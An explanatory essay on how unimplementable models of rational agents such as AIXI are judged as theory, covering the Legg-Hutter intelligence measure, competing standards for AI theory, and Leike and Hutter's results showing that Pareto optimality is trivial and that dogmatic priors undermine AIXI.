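# How theoretical models of rational agents are validated, and when they count as developed theory in AI

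## What a model of a rational agent is

A model of a rational agent is a mathematical definition of a decision-maker that chooses well by some stated standard. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists all work with such models. The usual standard is expected utility. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and a rational agent takes the action with the highest total. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, credit the formal version to Frank Ramsey in 1931 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. Economists later used models of perfectly rational agents to make forecasts and design markets. In AI, most of these models are normative, meaning that they define how an agent should decide, whether or not any person or machine decides that way.

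Some models of agents in AI have exact definitions and proven theorems, but nobody has built the agents they describe. Nobody could build AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, because no computer program can carry out its definition. Researchers therefore can't test AIXI as an engineer would test a design, by building it and watching whether it works. Any case for it has to rest instead on proofs, worked examples, simplified programs and comparisons with older theories. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a survey mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, calls the AIXI framework "our current best understood formal asymptotic limit of machine intelligence", though Hutter is a co-author of the survey.

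### Agents, environments and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. An agent sends an action to the environment, which sends back an observation and a numerical reward. Each such exchange is called a cycle, and the history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far.

Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a coin game in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In each cycle, the player guesses whether a toss of two coins will show 0, 1 or 2 heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one. Fair coins show exactly one head half the time, so the best plan is to guess 1 every time. A player who keeps count might find that the coins are biased and do better by changing the guess.

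A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history. "Always guess 1" is a policy, and so is "guess 1 for twenty rounds, then guess whatever number has come up most". An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. Neither definition specifies how the agent or the environment works internally. Legg and Hutter allow a policy to be anything from a computer program to a human pushing buttons, and they expressly include functions that no computer could calculate, which allows AIXI to count as a policy.

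The value of a policy in an environment is its expected total reward there, which depends on how many cycles are counted. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle with an agent that spends 80 cycles exploring, earning an average of 0.2 per cycle, and then earns 1.0 per cycle after that. After 100 cycles, the quick agent has earned 90 and the exploring agent 36. After 1,000 cycles, the totals are 900 and 936. A model therefore has to specify either a lifetime or a discount, a factor that reduces rewards more the later they come.

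Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, regards the problem of choosing a policy as formally solved when the agent knows the environment's probabilities, because the agent can calculate the value of each policy and choose the one with the highest value. But agents seldom know their environment.

### Two environments

Suppose an agent has two buttons and faces one of two environments, Red or Green, without knowing which. In Red, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. In Green, the rewards are swapped. Before seeing any data, the agent assigns a weight of 0.9 to Red and 0.1 to Green. These weights are its prior. The expected reward of pressing left is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and that of pressing right is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the agent presses left.

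The reward is 0. Using Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies each environment's weight by the probability of this result in that environment, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The result was impossible in Red, so Red's weight becomes 0.9 × 0 = 0. It was certain in Green, so Green's product is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, which rescales to 1. From then on, the agent presses right and expects a reward of 1 each time.

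The first press was rational even though it earned nothing. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a questioner offers you twenty ten-dollar notes one at a time and, unknown to you, will shoot you if you accept the thirteenth. Saying yes is still the intelligent answer. In these models, whether a choice is rational depends on the information the agent had when making it, even though luck also affects the outcome.

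The agent updates more slowly when the environments are noisier. Suppose each button pays off with probability 0.8 in the environment that favours it and 0.2 in the other. One reward of 0 after pressing left lowers the probability of Red only from 0.9 to about 0.69, so the agent rightly presses left again. A second 0 lowers it to 0.36, and the agent switches.

The agent also has to look further ahead than the next reward. Suppose left now gives 0.5 in both environments, while right gives 1 in Green and 0 in Red. Left has the higher expected next reward, 0.5 against 0.1. But pressing right once reveals the environment, and if it is Green, the agent can get 1 in every remaining cycle. With ten cycles to go, trying right first has an expected total of 5.05, against 5 for always pressing left. With eight to go, always pressing left is better. The agent needs no separate rule for curiosity because,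 as Genewein and colleagues point out for AIXI, exploration results from maximising expected reward over the whole future.

These examples assume a list of environments and the weights on it, neither of which Bayes' rule supplies. Swapping the 0.9 and the 0.1 in the original game would make the agent start with the other button. If the list omits the true environment, the agent may never learn which environment it is in.

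### All computable environments

AIXI's list contains every environment whose probabilities a computer program can generate. Legg and Hutter restrict their own version of the list in this way because most conceivable environments have no finite description, and most have too little structure for an agent to learn anything. The list still includes random environments such as a series of coin tosses, because a very short program can assign each toss a probability of one half, even though no program can print a typical run of tosses.

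Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Almost anyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 will say 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. To define "simple" exactly, Legg and Hutter use Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a thing. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long irregular string has high complexity because generally no program much shorter than the string can print it.

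An environment μ then has weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so each additional bit halves the weight. An environment whose shortest program is 20 bits long gets about a thousandth of the weight of one whose shortest program is 10 bits long. A prior like this, which covers all computable environments and favours those with short programs, is a universal prior.

Program length depends on the programming language, which the formal theory represents as a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs. Switching machines changes K by at most the length of a translation program. Legg and Hutter expect that length to be small for reasonable machines, but Genewein and colleagues allow that the choice of machine may matter in practice. Even with a translation program of only 100 bits, switching machines could change the relative weights of two environments by a factor of $2^{100}$.

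*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines the class of environments more carefully, as the "lower semicomputable chronological conditional semimeasures". "Chronological" means that what the agent sees can depend on its earlier actions but not on later ones. "Lower semicomputable" means that a program can approach each probability from below, but can't generally tell how close it is. A semimeasure's probabilities may add up to less than 1, to allow for programs that stop producing output partway.

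### AIXI in one line

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent as a single expression, which he calls somewhat simplified:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here k is the current cycle and m is the final one. The letters a, o and r are the action, observation and reward in the cycle given by their subscript. U is the reference machine, q is a program that serves as the environment, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits.

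The expression is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every program $q$ that prints exactly the observations and rewards $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$ when $U$ runs it on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. Each such program contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so the sum is the weight of one complete life of the agent, made up of its past and one possible future. Because the string includes the past, the sum excludes any program that would have printed something other than what the agent saw. This is how AIXI learns, and it is the same operation that took Red to zero. All the programs are deterministic, but Hutter notes that a random environment is a mixture of deterministic ones, so the sum covers random environments too.

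The square bracket holds the reward from the present cycle to the end of a possible life. Sums and maxima alternate in front of it. The sum over $o_m r_m$ takes a weighted average over what the environment might send back in the last cycle, which the agent does not control. The maximum over $a_m$ takes the best last action the agent can choose. The same pair repeats for each cycle back to the present one, much as a chess program works back from the end of a line of play. The "arg max" at the front returns the best action rather than its score. The weights need not add up to 1, because dividing every score by the same number does not change which action scores highest.

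If the agent has one cycle to live and the only programs are Red and Green, with weights 0.9 and 0.1, the expression shrinks to the sum at the start of the example: 0.9 for left, 0.1 for right. (Powers of two cannot give exactly nine to one. A program that is three bits shorter than its rival gets eight times the weight.)

Choosing the sets of possible actions and perceptions, the machine U and the lifetime m fully specifies AIXI. These choices determine every action, so Hutter calls AIXI a complete theory rather than a framework, which is a partial specification that leaves essential parts, such as the prior, to the user. Kim and Lee (2026) use the name more loosely in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. They define AIXI as the optimal policy in a mixture of environments, for any countable class of environments and any prior that gives each one a positive weight, so the name covers a family of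 agents.

The definition also contains idealisations, deliberate simplifications that are false of any real machine. It puts no limit on computing time. It also treats the agent as separate from the world and exchanging symbols with it, whereas a robot is an embedded agent, meaning that it is part of the world it reasons about and the world can alter or damage it. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI is not on its own list of environments because it is incomputable, so it cannot form the hypothesis that the world contains a second AIXI.

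### The Legg-Hutter measure

The same ingredients yield a score for any agent at all. Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of a policy π as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where E is the set of computable environments whose rewards never total more than 1, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the value of π in environment μ. In words, let the agent loose in every environment, note the reward it can expect in each, and add these up with simple environments counting for more.

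Red and Green can illustrate the measure on a small scale. Suppose the game lasts ten cycles and each success earns a tenth of a point. A policy that always presses left scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90. A policy that presses left and switches after a failure scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The second policy scores 0.09 more because it can learn. On the full measure, Legg and Hutter expect that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, below a simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, because Deep Blue can only play chess.

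AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. They acknowledge that this is because they derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. The measure precisely defines what AIXI maximises, so the top score is not independent evidence in AIXI's favour.

### Four other models

AIXI idealises learning and planning in an unknown world. Other models idealise other parts of good decision-making.

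*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) models an idealised reasoner that is uncertain about mathematics, such as how strongly to believe a conjecture before anyone has proved it. The model treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices and requires that no efficiently computable trading strategy can exploit them for unlimited profit at limited risk. It does not cover how the reasoner chooses actions.

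*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function and choose the output that would have the best results, counting the effects on anyone who runs or predicts the same function. The theory idealises the agent by assuming that it knows what depends on that output.

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites any part of its own code as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The machine is an idealised model of self-improvement in which every change requires such a proof.

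Bounded optimality is Russell and Subramanian's standard for agents on real hardware. By this standard, the best agent is the one whose program does best in a given set of environments, among all the programs that a given machine can run. The definition includes the machine's limits but idealises the designer, who has to find that program.

### Three senses of "never implemented"

An implementation of a model is a running program derived from it, usually with some parts replaced. People who object that nobody has implemented a model may mean any of three things.

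A model of a rational agent may be incomputable. No program returns AIXI's action for every history, however long it runs or however fast the hardware. Hutter describes AIXI as limit-computable, meaning that a program can make successive guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, but nothing indicates when they have settled. Predicting whether a program will ever halt is similar. One can guess "no", run the program, and change the guess to "yes" if it halts. The guess is always right eventually, but an observer who still sees "no" cannot be sure that it is correct.

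A different complaint is that a model is computable but far too slow. Hutter's AIXI*tl*, a cut-down version of AIXI, considers only programs within a length l and a time limit t, and needs computing time of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. At a length of 100 bits, which is less than thirteen characters of text, there are about $10^{30}$ candidate programs, and a machine that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm for logical induction but call it "ultimately impractical". Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess program that always finds the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long.

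Lastly, the agent may be feasible but unbuilt. Russell and Subramanian call an agent feasible on a given machine if some program for that machine produces each action at the moment it is due, which is a much stricter requirement than computability. They imagine a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory playing chess under tournament rules. The memory holds about 67 million bits, so there are 2 to the power of 67 million possible programs. Because that number is finite, at least one of the programs has the best expected results against human grandmasters. It would run on that computer, but nobody knows which one it is. In simple settings, the best program can be found. For an agent with a fixed deadline and a stock of decision procedures of known speed and quality, Russell and Subramanian prove that the best program is the best single procedure that finishes in time.

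The Gödel machine is computable by design, since Schmidhuber specifies it as software, but that does not settle how long its search for a useful proof would take. Functional decision theory cannot be classified as computable or uncomputable, because its definition is incomplete. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory general account of how an agent should work out what would follow if its decision function, which is a fixed piece of mathematics, had a different output. In textbook problems, whoever writes the problem stipulates the answer.

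These obstacles differ in whether they can be overcome. Nothing will make AIXI computable. Better algorithms might reduce the slowness, although the running time includes a factor of $2^l$, so each added bit of program length doubles the work. The chess program only has to be found. Russell and Subramanian think such gaps do harm, because people who build AI systems end up ignoring a theory whose ideal no program can meet. Genewein and colleagues liken AIXI to thermodynamics, which does not immediately yield a recipe for a combustion engine, and nobody calls thermodynamics undeveloped for that reason. But thermodynamics could be tested against working engines, and no machine implements AIXI. Does incomputability, slowness or the mere absence of the agent stop a model from being a developed theory?

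## Standards proposed for a theory in AI

Whether a model of a rational agent counts as developed theory depends on what a theory in AI is for. Several researchers have proposed standards for judging theories. Some mainly want an exact statement of a problem, and others want help in building machines. Two of the standards date from 1977 and 1984, well before AIXI, so neither was designed to include or exclude it.

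### Frameworks, models and theories

People in AI use the word "theory" for very different things. "Maximise expected utility" is a framework, because it doesn't determine what an agent does until someone supplies the probabilities and the values. In the ten-cycle game with the Red and Green environments, the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 turned that framework into a model, a definition complete enough to determine every action the agent takes. A theory consists of one or more models together with claims about them, including theorems and some statement of the problems or systems the theorems apply to.

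Bounded optimality is a framework that yields a model once someone specifies a machine and a set of environments. One such model is Russell and Subramanian's chess-playing computer with eight megabytes of memory. Functional decision theory is still a framework because its definition is incomplete. AIXI becomes a model once someone chooses its reference machine and lifetime. The candidate for a theory is universal artificial intelligence, Hutter's name for the body of definitions and results around AIXI.

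Hutter claims that AIXI is the first "sound and complete" theory of an optimal agent in an unknown computable environment. He calls it complete because it is fully specified, unlike Bayesian statistics, which leaves the prior open. He calls it sound because its definition contains no contradiction. He contrasts this with programs that reason from large stores of stated facts, where contradictions can be very hard to avoid.

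Logicians use both words differently, calling a proof system sound if everything it proves is true and complete if it proves everything that is true. Freedom from contradiction is a weaker property than soundness in this sense, since "All swans are white" contains no contradiction but is false.

"Complete" can mean that a definition fixes every action an agent takes, or that a proof system proves every true statement about those actions. AIXI's definition is complete in the first sense, but no proof system whose proofs a program can list proves every true statement of the form "after this history, AIXI presses left" and no false ones. If one did, a program could find AIXI's next action by listing proofs until the right statement turned up. That is impossible, because no program can compute AIXI's actions.

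Even in Hutter's own sense, AIXI's completeness has a weakness, because he allows any "reasonable" reference machine. Two people who choose different machines start from different priors, as two Bayesians might. Bayesians have more freedom, though, since they can give a computable environment zero weight, while every reference machine gives it some. AIXI without a named machine is therefore best described as a narrow framework.

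Soundness and completeness in this sense are also easy to achieve. The policy "always press left" is free of contradiction and specifies every action. Hutter's further claim that AIXI is universal and optimal distinguishes it from that policy, and this claim needs theorems to support it.

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, told Communications of the ACM that AI needs several kinds of theory. A definitional theory explains what it means for a system to be intelligent. A design theory explains which architectures and mechanisms can produce such a system, and a survival theory explains how the system can keep operating in a dangerous and open world. Dietterich thinks researchers have some definitional and design theories but no survival theory. By this division, AIXI is a definitional theory. It can hardly be a survival theory, because its definition places the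 agent outside the world, where nothing can damage it.

### The problem before the program

David Marr, who studied vision at MIT, gave the best-known argument for defining a problem before trying to solve it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Marr (1977) splits the solution of an information-processing problem into what he calls the theory of the computation, which sets out what a system computes and why, and an algorithm, which sets out how the system computes it.

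Marr's example is the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal such as a musical chord into the pure tones that make it up. A digital computer can carry out the transform with an algorithm, and an arrangement of lenses can do it with light. Both perform the same computation, and finding a faster algorithm adds nothing to what is known about the transform itself. Marr adds that once researchers have established such a theory, they don't have to do the work again.

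AIXI's definition could count as a theory of this kind without any program. But Marr also says that a full result in AI requires researchers to isolate a problem, formulate the theory, construct an algorithm and demonstrate that it works. The last two steps are impossible for AIXI itself.

Marr's remarks on chess raise another difficulty. He writes that "Take the opponent's king" defines the goal of chess but hardly describes the computational problem of reaching it. Exhaustive search, which follows every line of play to its end, solves chess in principle, but he thinks the real interest lies in finding the pieces of computation that people apply to the game. AIXI looks much like exhaustive search, since its formula covers every program and every possible future. A defender of AIXI can answer that the formula also specifies how to weigh evidence about an unknown environment, a problem that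 does not arise in chess, where the players know the rules. Marr leaves such cases to judgement, which he compares to mathematicians deciding whether a result is a substantial new theorem.

Marr expected even a clean theory to be computable. He and Nishihara had proposed that vision represents three-dimensional shapes as something like stick figures. Marr says that this would be "little more than speculation" unless someone showed that a system could compute such a description from an image. Their proposal was about what happens in vision, whereas Hutter does not claim that any brain or machine carries out AIXI. For a normative model, the nearest equivalent of Marr's demand is that some feasible system should be able to approximate the ideal.

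Marr suspected that some problems have no clean theory, because many processes interact and all of them matter. His example was protein folding, where the most promising approach at the time was to simulate the amino acids and the forces on them in detail until the simulation settled. In his view, the only possible merit of such a solution is that it works, so its lasting contribution is negligible if nobody has implemented it or if it performs poorly. AIXI is a clean definition, so critics who dismiss it merely because nobody has run it are applying a test that Marr designed for large, untidy programs.

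In *We Need Better Standards for AI Research*, John McCarthy (1984), one of the founders of AI, describes a problem he calls the "Look, ma, no hands" syndrome. Researchers report that a computer has done something new without making clear how the work advances science or helps other researchers. Often they have tried only one sample problem and may not know whether the program would solve any others.

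McCarthy considers it a better result to identify a new mechanism and show that it is necessary or sufficient for some class of problems. His example is alpha-beta, a method that lets a game-playing program skip positions that cannot affect its choice. Suppose a chess program has found one move that guarantees a draw, and then finds that a second move allows a reply that loses the game. It can reject the second move without examining the other replies. McCarthy says that without alpha-beta, a program must sometimes examine the square of the number of positions it would examine with it, such as a million million instead of a million.

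McCarthy's standard does not require a complete working system, since alpha-beta is not a game-playing program by itself. But alpha-beta is useful because it saves computing time, which AIXI's definition ignores. To meet the standard, AIXI's supporters would have to name a class of environments and prove that a universal prior combined with planning is sufficient or necessary for good behaviour there.

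McCarthy has separate criteria for formalisations, by which he means attempts to state common-sense facts and principles of reasoning in a logical language. One is generality. For example, adding liquids to a robot's language for solid objects should not require redefining the existing terms. The other is epistemological adequacy, which means that the language can express the facts that a person or robot in a given situation is likely to need and be able to know.

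AIXI is not a logical language, but the comparison is still useful. AIXI is extremely general because its list of environments includes every computable one, and a new task requires no new terms. It does worse on adequacy. Its definition gives a user no way to enter a fact such as "the stove is hot", so the agent would have to work this out from its observations and rewards. Hutter says that whatever categories AIXI uses are implicit in the programs that fit its history. AIXI also cannot represent a second AIXI, which is another gap in its adequacy.

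### Guidance for builders

In *Theories of Artificial Intelligence*, Pei Wang (2012), a computer scientist at Temple University, proposes correctness, concreteness and compactness as criteria for a theory in AI. Wang and Goertzel's *Introduction* to the same volume explains that a theory should be correct according to what is known about human intelligence, concrete about how to build intelligent machines, and compact in its structure and content. Researchers should balance these criteria against each other.

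AIXI is compact, since its formula fits on one line, although understanding it requires the theory of computation. Correctness is harder to apply because Hutter expects any model of human intelligence to be messy and aims instead to capture ideal rational behaviour, so a mismatch with people would not trouble him. AIXI is weak on concreteness. Wang and Goertzel remark that nobody can implement Hutter's design directly, though people can approximate it in various ways. Hutter points to programs derived from AIXI that learned simple games.

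Wang's definition of intelligence also gives him a more basic reason to resist the model. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, he defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". AIXI starts with almost no knowledge but has unlimited computing resources. Hutter can treat unlimited computing as a harmless simplification to be corrected later, but under Wang's definition it removes part of what a theory of intelligence is supposed to explain.

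Builders need help with choices such as the size of a neural network's layers. The physicist Adriano Barra told Communications of the ACM that people who design a network without a theory choose a number of neurons for the first layer, guess how much larger the second should be, and keep adjusting until the network works. AIXI's definition includes no neurons or layers, so it doesn't help with this choice.

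A model can guide the design of real machines even if nobody can build the model itself. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes theories of neural networks with infinitely wide layers. Nobody can build such a network, but its behaviour during training is much simpler than that of a real one. Researchers have used these theories to predict how the best learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment in training, changes as real networks grow. The infinite network is useful because theorists know how finite networks behave as they get wider. A model like AIXI, which nobody can build either, would need a comparable link to finite machines before it could guide their design.

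### Contact with evidence

Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of rigor in AI. Conceptual rigor means clear terms and explicit assumptions. Epistemic rigor means sound methods for establishing knowledge, including proofs and controlled experiments, with results that others can reproduce, predict and explain. Operational rigor means that systems perform reliably in use. He argues that operational rigor often substitutes for understanding in current AI, because developers can improve a system's scores on standard tests without knowing why it works.

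An unimplemented model can have a great deal of conceptual rigor, and some epistemic rigor if its theorems are informative. It has no operational rigor because there is no system to test. Nguyen still accepts formal accounts of intelligence, such as Legg and Hutter's measure, as "idealizations amenable to study rather than as core foundations". He contrasts intelligence with mass and charge, on which physics depends. Researchers who disagree about what intelligence is can still build and compare AI systems, and few would have to change anything if someone found a fault in the Legg-Hutter measure.

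This claim is about how the field uses the measure, not whether the measure is good. Nguyen also says that better theory would matter more for making sure that highly capable systems pursue the goals people intend. He argues that test scores are not enough for this because developers need to know what a system will do outside its training conditions.

Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, starts from the empirical sciences. *What Makes a Good Theory, and How Do We Make a Theory Good?* (Guest, 2024) defines a theory as a proposition that introduces causal relations to describe, explain or predict a set of phenomena. AIXI on its own is not a theory in this sense, because it makes no claim about how any existing system behaves. Guest does not rule out theories without causal claims, such as those in mathematics, and invites readers to apply her criteria to them where useful.

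Guest proposes four criteria. Metaphysical commitment requires a theory's supporters to identify what they take for granted and to keep different versions of the theory apart. This matters for AIXI because Kim and Lee also use that name for a wider family of agents, and a theorem about Hutter's agent may not hold for that family. Discursive survival requires that interested outsiders can understand the theory and that it can withstand their criticism. Exact definitions help, though Guest warns that authors can also use formalism to dazzle their colleagues.

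The criterion that matters most for unimplemented models is the empirical interface, the connection between a theory and observations. Guest accepts that a theory may be good before it is ready for data, as long as its supporters are clear about its state and work towards such a connection. She faults formal work that lacks a clear account of its terms and intended application, and she is wary of theories so flexible that they can account for anything. The last criterion, minimising harm, covers the harmful ideas in a theory's intellectual history and the damage its use has done or could do. Her main example is eugenics, which governments turned into policy. If nobody can run a definition on a computer, any harm would come from the systems or policies that people based on it.

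A mathematical theory can be very hard to refute. In his online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang explains why by distinguishing "open" from "closed" theories. Scientists revise an open theory when its predictions fail. The conclusions of a closed theory follow from its definitions and axioms, so a failed application shows only that the theory doesn't fit that case. Euclid's geometry is closed. The angles of a large triangle on the Earth's surface add up to more than 180 degrees because the surface is curved, which doesn't make Euclid's theorems false. Similarly, if a program derived from AIXI plays a game badly, Hutter's equations remain true, and a supporter can always blame the approximation.

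### Where the standards conflict

AIXI does well by standards based on exact specification but badly by those based on guidance for builders. The reverse is true of large neural networks. Builders know how to make them, but nobody has a clean account, of the kind Marr wanted, of what they compute and why. Dietterich told Communications of the ACM that deep learning gives exciting results for which researchers lack good theory.

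One way to remove the conflict is to accept Dietterich's division of labour and judge AIXI only as a definition of intelligence. That is fair, but supporters who excuse AIXI from helping engineers because it is a definition can't also present it as a solution to the problem of building intelligent machines. Hutter comes close to doing both when he calls AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem (the quotation marks are his) and, in the same sentence, describes it as more a formal definition than an algorithm.

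The standards also differ on generality. McCarthy considers it a virtue and wants authors to state how general their work is. Guest's warning about theories that fit everything points to a drawback of generality. A model that applies to every computable environment may provide little information about the environments that real agents face.

Correctness and compactness can conflict as well. Marr describes Bela Julesz's neat theory that people can tell two textures apart only if the textures differ in certain simple statistics. Julesz then found textures that differ in those statistics but still look the same. Marr explained texture with a collection of untidy processes and accepted the loss of elegance. Wang sees no objective procedure for making such choices. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he says that people can rationally prefer different theories because their goals and experience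 differ.

### Five questions

Much of what these standards require of a model of a rational agent reduces to five questions:

1. Is the model fully specified?
2. Do its theorems exclude anything?
3. Can bounded systems approach it?
4. What would count against it?
5. Has it helped anyone else's work?

A model is fully specified if its definition determines exactly one action for every history. The definition need not be computable. Functional decision theory does not yet meet this standard outside textbook problems.

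A theorem excludes something if it separates good policies from bad ones. In the ten-cycle game with Red and Green, with one point for each success, a policy that always presses left earns 10 in Red and 0 in Green. A policy that starts by pressing left and switches after a failure earns 10 in Red and 9 in Green. A theorem might show that, under some prior, no policy does better than the switching policy. But the same is true of always pressing left if the prior gives Red all the weight, and of always pressing right if it gives Green all the weight, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer any of the three. A proof that the switching policy earns at least 9 in both environments is far more useful, because neither of the other two policies does so.

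To show that bounded systems, which have limited time and memory, can approach an ideal, researchers have to define closeness to it and then prove or measure that closeness, as theorists have done for very wide neural networks. A program that takes its name and general plan from the model doesn't meet this standard on that basis alone, because its programmers may have replaced the parts that made the ideal good.

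A proof could count against a normative model by showing that its ideal agent does badly by the model's own standard. So could an example of a decision in which the model's advice is plainly bad, although people often disagree about which advice is bad. Ordinary behaviour does not count against a normative model; gamblers who misjudge the odds, for example, do not refute probability theory. If a model's supporters can name no proof, example or experiment that would change their minds, Guest's worry about theories that fit anything applies to that model.

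The question of whether a theory helps other people's work comes from McCarthy's complaint that readers could not see how a new program helped anyone else. *Making a theory useful* (2004), a paper in social psychology, treats producing new ideas and discoveries as a theory's main purpose, and testability, coherence and economy as ways to serve it. Citations are weak evidence that a theory has helped other researchers, who often cite a famous definition without using it. Better evidence is that they proved or built something they would not have reached without the model. Hutter hoped in 2012 that AIXI would become a "gold standard" for practical programs to aim at. Whether it has done so is a historical question that theorems about AIXI cannot settle.

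## Theorems about optimality

Most of the formal case for AIXI rests on theorems that it is optimal. Each theorem depends on an optimality notion, a precise sense in which one policy is at least as good as all others. If every policy satisfies the notion, the theorem is true but gives no reason to prefer AIXI. Even if the notion excludes some policies, the property it describes must also be desirable.

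The simplest notion of optimality requires a policy to earn the highest possible value in the true environment, which makes it useless for judging an agent that doesn't know its environment. A more suitable notion requires the highest average value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI's optimality in this second sense as the basis for the Legg-Hutter measure, but AIXI has it by definition. Independent support for AIXI would have to come from a notion that doesn't refer to AIXI's prior.

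### Pareto optimality

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, a property defined without a prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In the ten-cycle game, switching after a failure does as well in Red as always pressing left, and better in Green, so always pressing left is not Pareto optimal. With only these two environments, Pareto optimality distinguishes a good policy from a bad one.

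The proof for AIXI is short. If another agent did at least as well as AIXI in every computable environment and better in one, it would have a higher weighted average than AIXI, because a universal prior gives every environment a positive weight. But AIXI has the highest weighted average, so no such agent can exist.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal when the environments considered include all computable ones. For any policy and any rival, the proof constructs a "buddy environment", in which the policy earns high reward and the rival earns low reward. Jan Leike was Hutter's doctoral student, so this criticism came from within the research programme.

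Adding a third environment to Red and Green shows how this works. In the new environment, the first press earns 0 whichever button the agent chooses. If the second press is left, the agent earns 1 in each of the nine remaining cycles. Otherwise it earns 0 from then on. Always pressing left therefore earns 9. An agent following the switching policy presses left, receives 0, then presses right and earns nothing. The switching policy no longer does at least as well as always pressing left in every environment, so it no longer rules that policy out.

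The general proof follows the same steps. If a rival does better than a policy in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. The buddy environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the policy's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. A program for this environment needs to store only one finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even if the policy is not. It is therefore on AIXI's list, and the rival does worse in it than the policy does.

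Hutter's theorem remains true, but it doesn't show that AIXI is better than an agent that always presses left. Leike and Hutter add that the buddy environment needs only a finite memory, so the same problem arises for much smaller lists of environments.

### The dogmatic prior

Balanced Pareto optimality is stricter and lets gains in some environments make up for losses in others. A policy satisfies it if no other policy has a higher average value across all environments, weighted by the prior. This is the same as having the highest Legg-Hutter score. The notion excludes some policies, but which ones depends on the weights, and these depend on the choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter show that a bad choice of machine can do a lot of damage.

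Rewards in this analysis lie between 0 and 1, and so does the value of a policy, which is a weighted average of its future rewards. Suppose AIXI has been pressing left and can expect a value of 0.1 if it continues, but in the true environment pressing right would give a reward of 1 in every cycle.

A "dogmatic prior" for AIXI combines an ordinary universal prior with one extra environment. That environment behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts as long as the agent presses left, but if the agent ever presses right, the reward is 0 forever. Leike and Hutter give the extra environment a weight of 1/2 and multiply the ordinary prior by ε/2, where ε is a small number they choose. With ε = 0.01, the weights are 0.5 and 0.005, which rescale to about 0.9901 and 0.0099.

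AIXI then compares its options:

- Pressing left is worth 0.1, because both parts of the prior agree about what happens if the agent continues.
- Pressing right is worth 0 according to the extra environment and at most 1 according to the ordinary prior, so its value is at most 0.9901 × 0 + 0.0099 × 1 = 0.0099.

AIXI presses left and observes what both parts predicted, so Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same number and their ratio stays the same. After a million cycles, the weights are still 0.9901 and 0.0099. The agent loses 0.9 per cycle and never finds out, because only pressing right would produce evidence against the extra environment. It would consider pressing right only if the expected value of pressing left fell to about 0.01.

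In the original game with Red and Green, the agent also started with a wrong belief, but it tested that belief by acting on it. The dogmatic prior keeps the agent from testing its belief. It still counts as a universal prior because it gives every computable environment a positive weight.

The same construction works for any computable policy that earns more than a minimal reward. Leike and Hutter consider an agent that earns 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. If the dogma requires a policy that gets only every third bit right, AIXI earns an average of 1/3 per bit, while random guessing would earn 1/2. An agent that maximizes only its next reward avoids this problem in this task, because the threat affects only later rewards.

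These results also undermine the Legg-Hutter measure as an objective score. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses a different universal prior. The measure's prior can also be chosen to give any particular version of AIXI a low score. For each version, there is an environment that gives reward 0 forever if the agent starts with AIXI's first action and reward 1 forever if it starts with any other. If the measure gives this environment a weight of 0.999, that AIXI scores less than 0.001 and some very simple policies score more than 0.999. For a suitable prior, even doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

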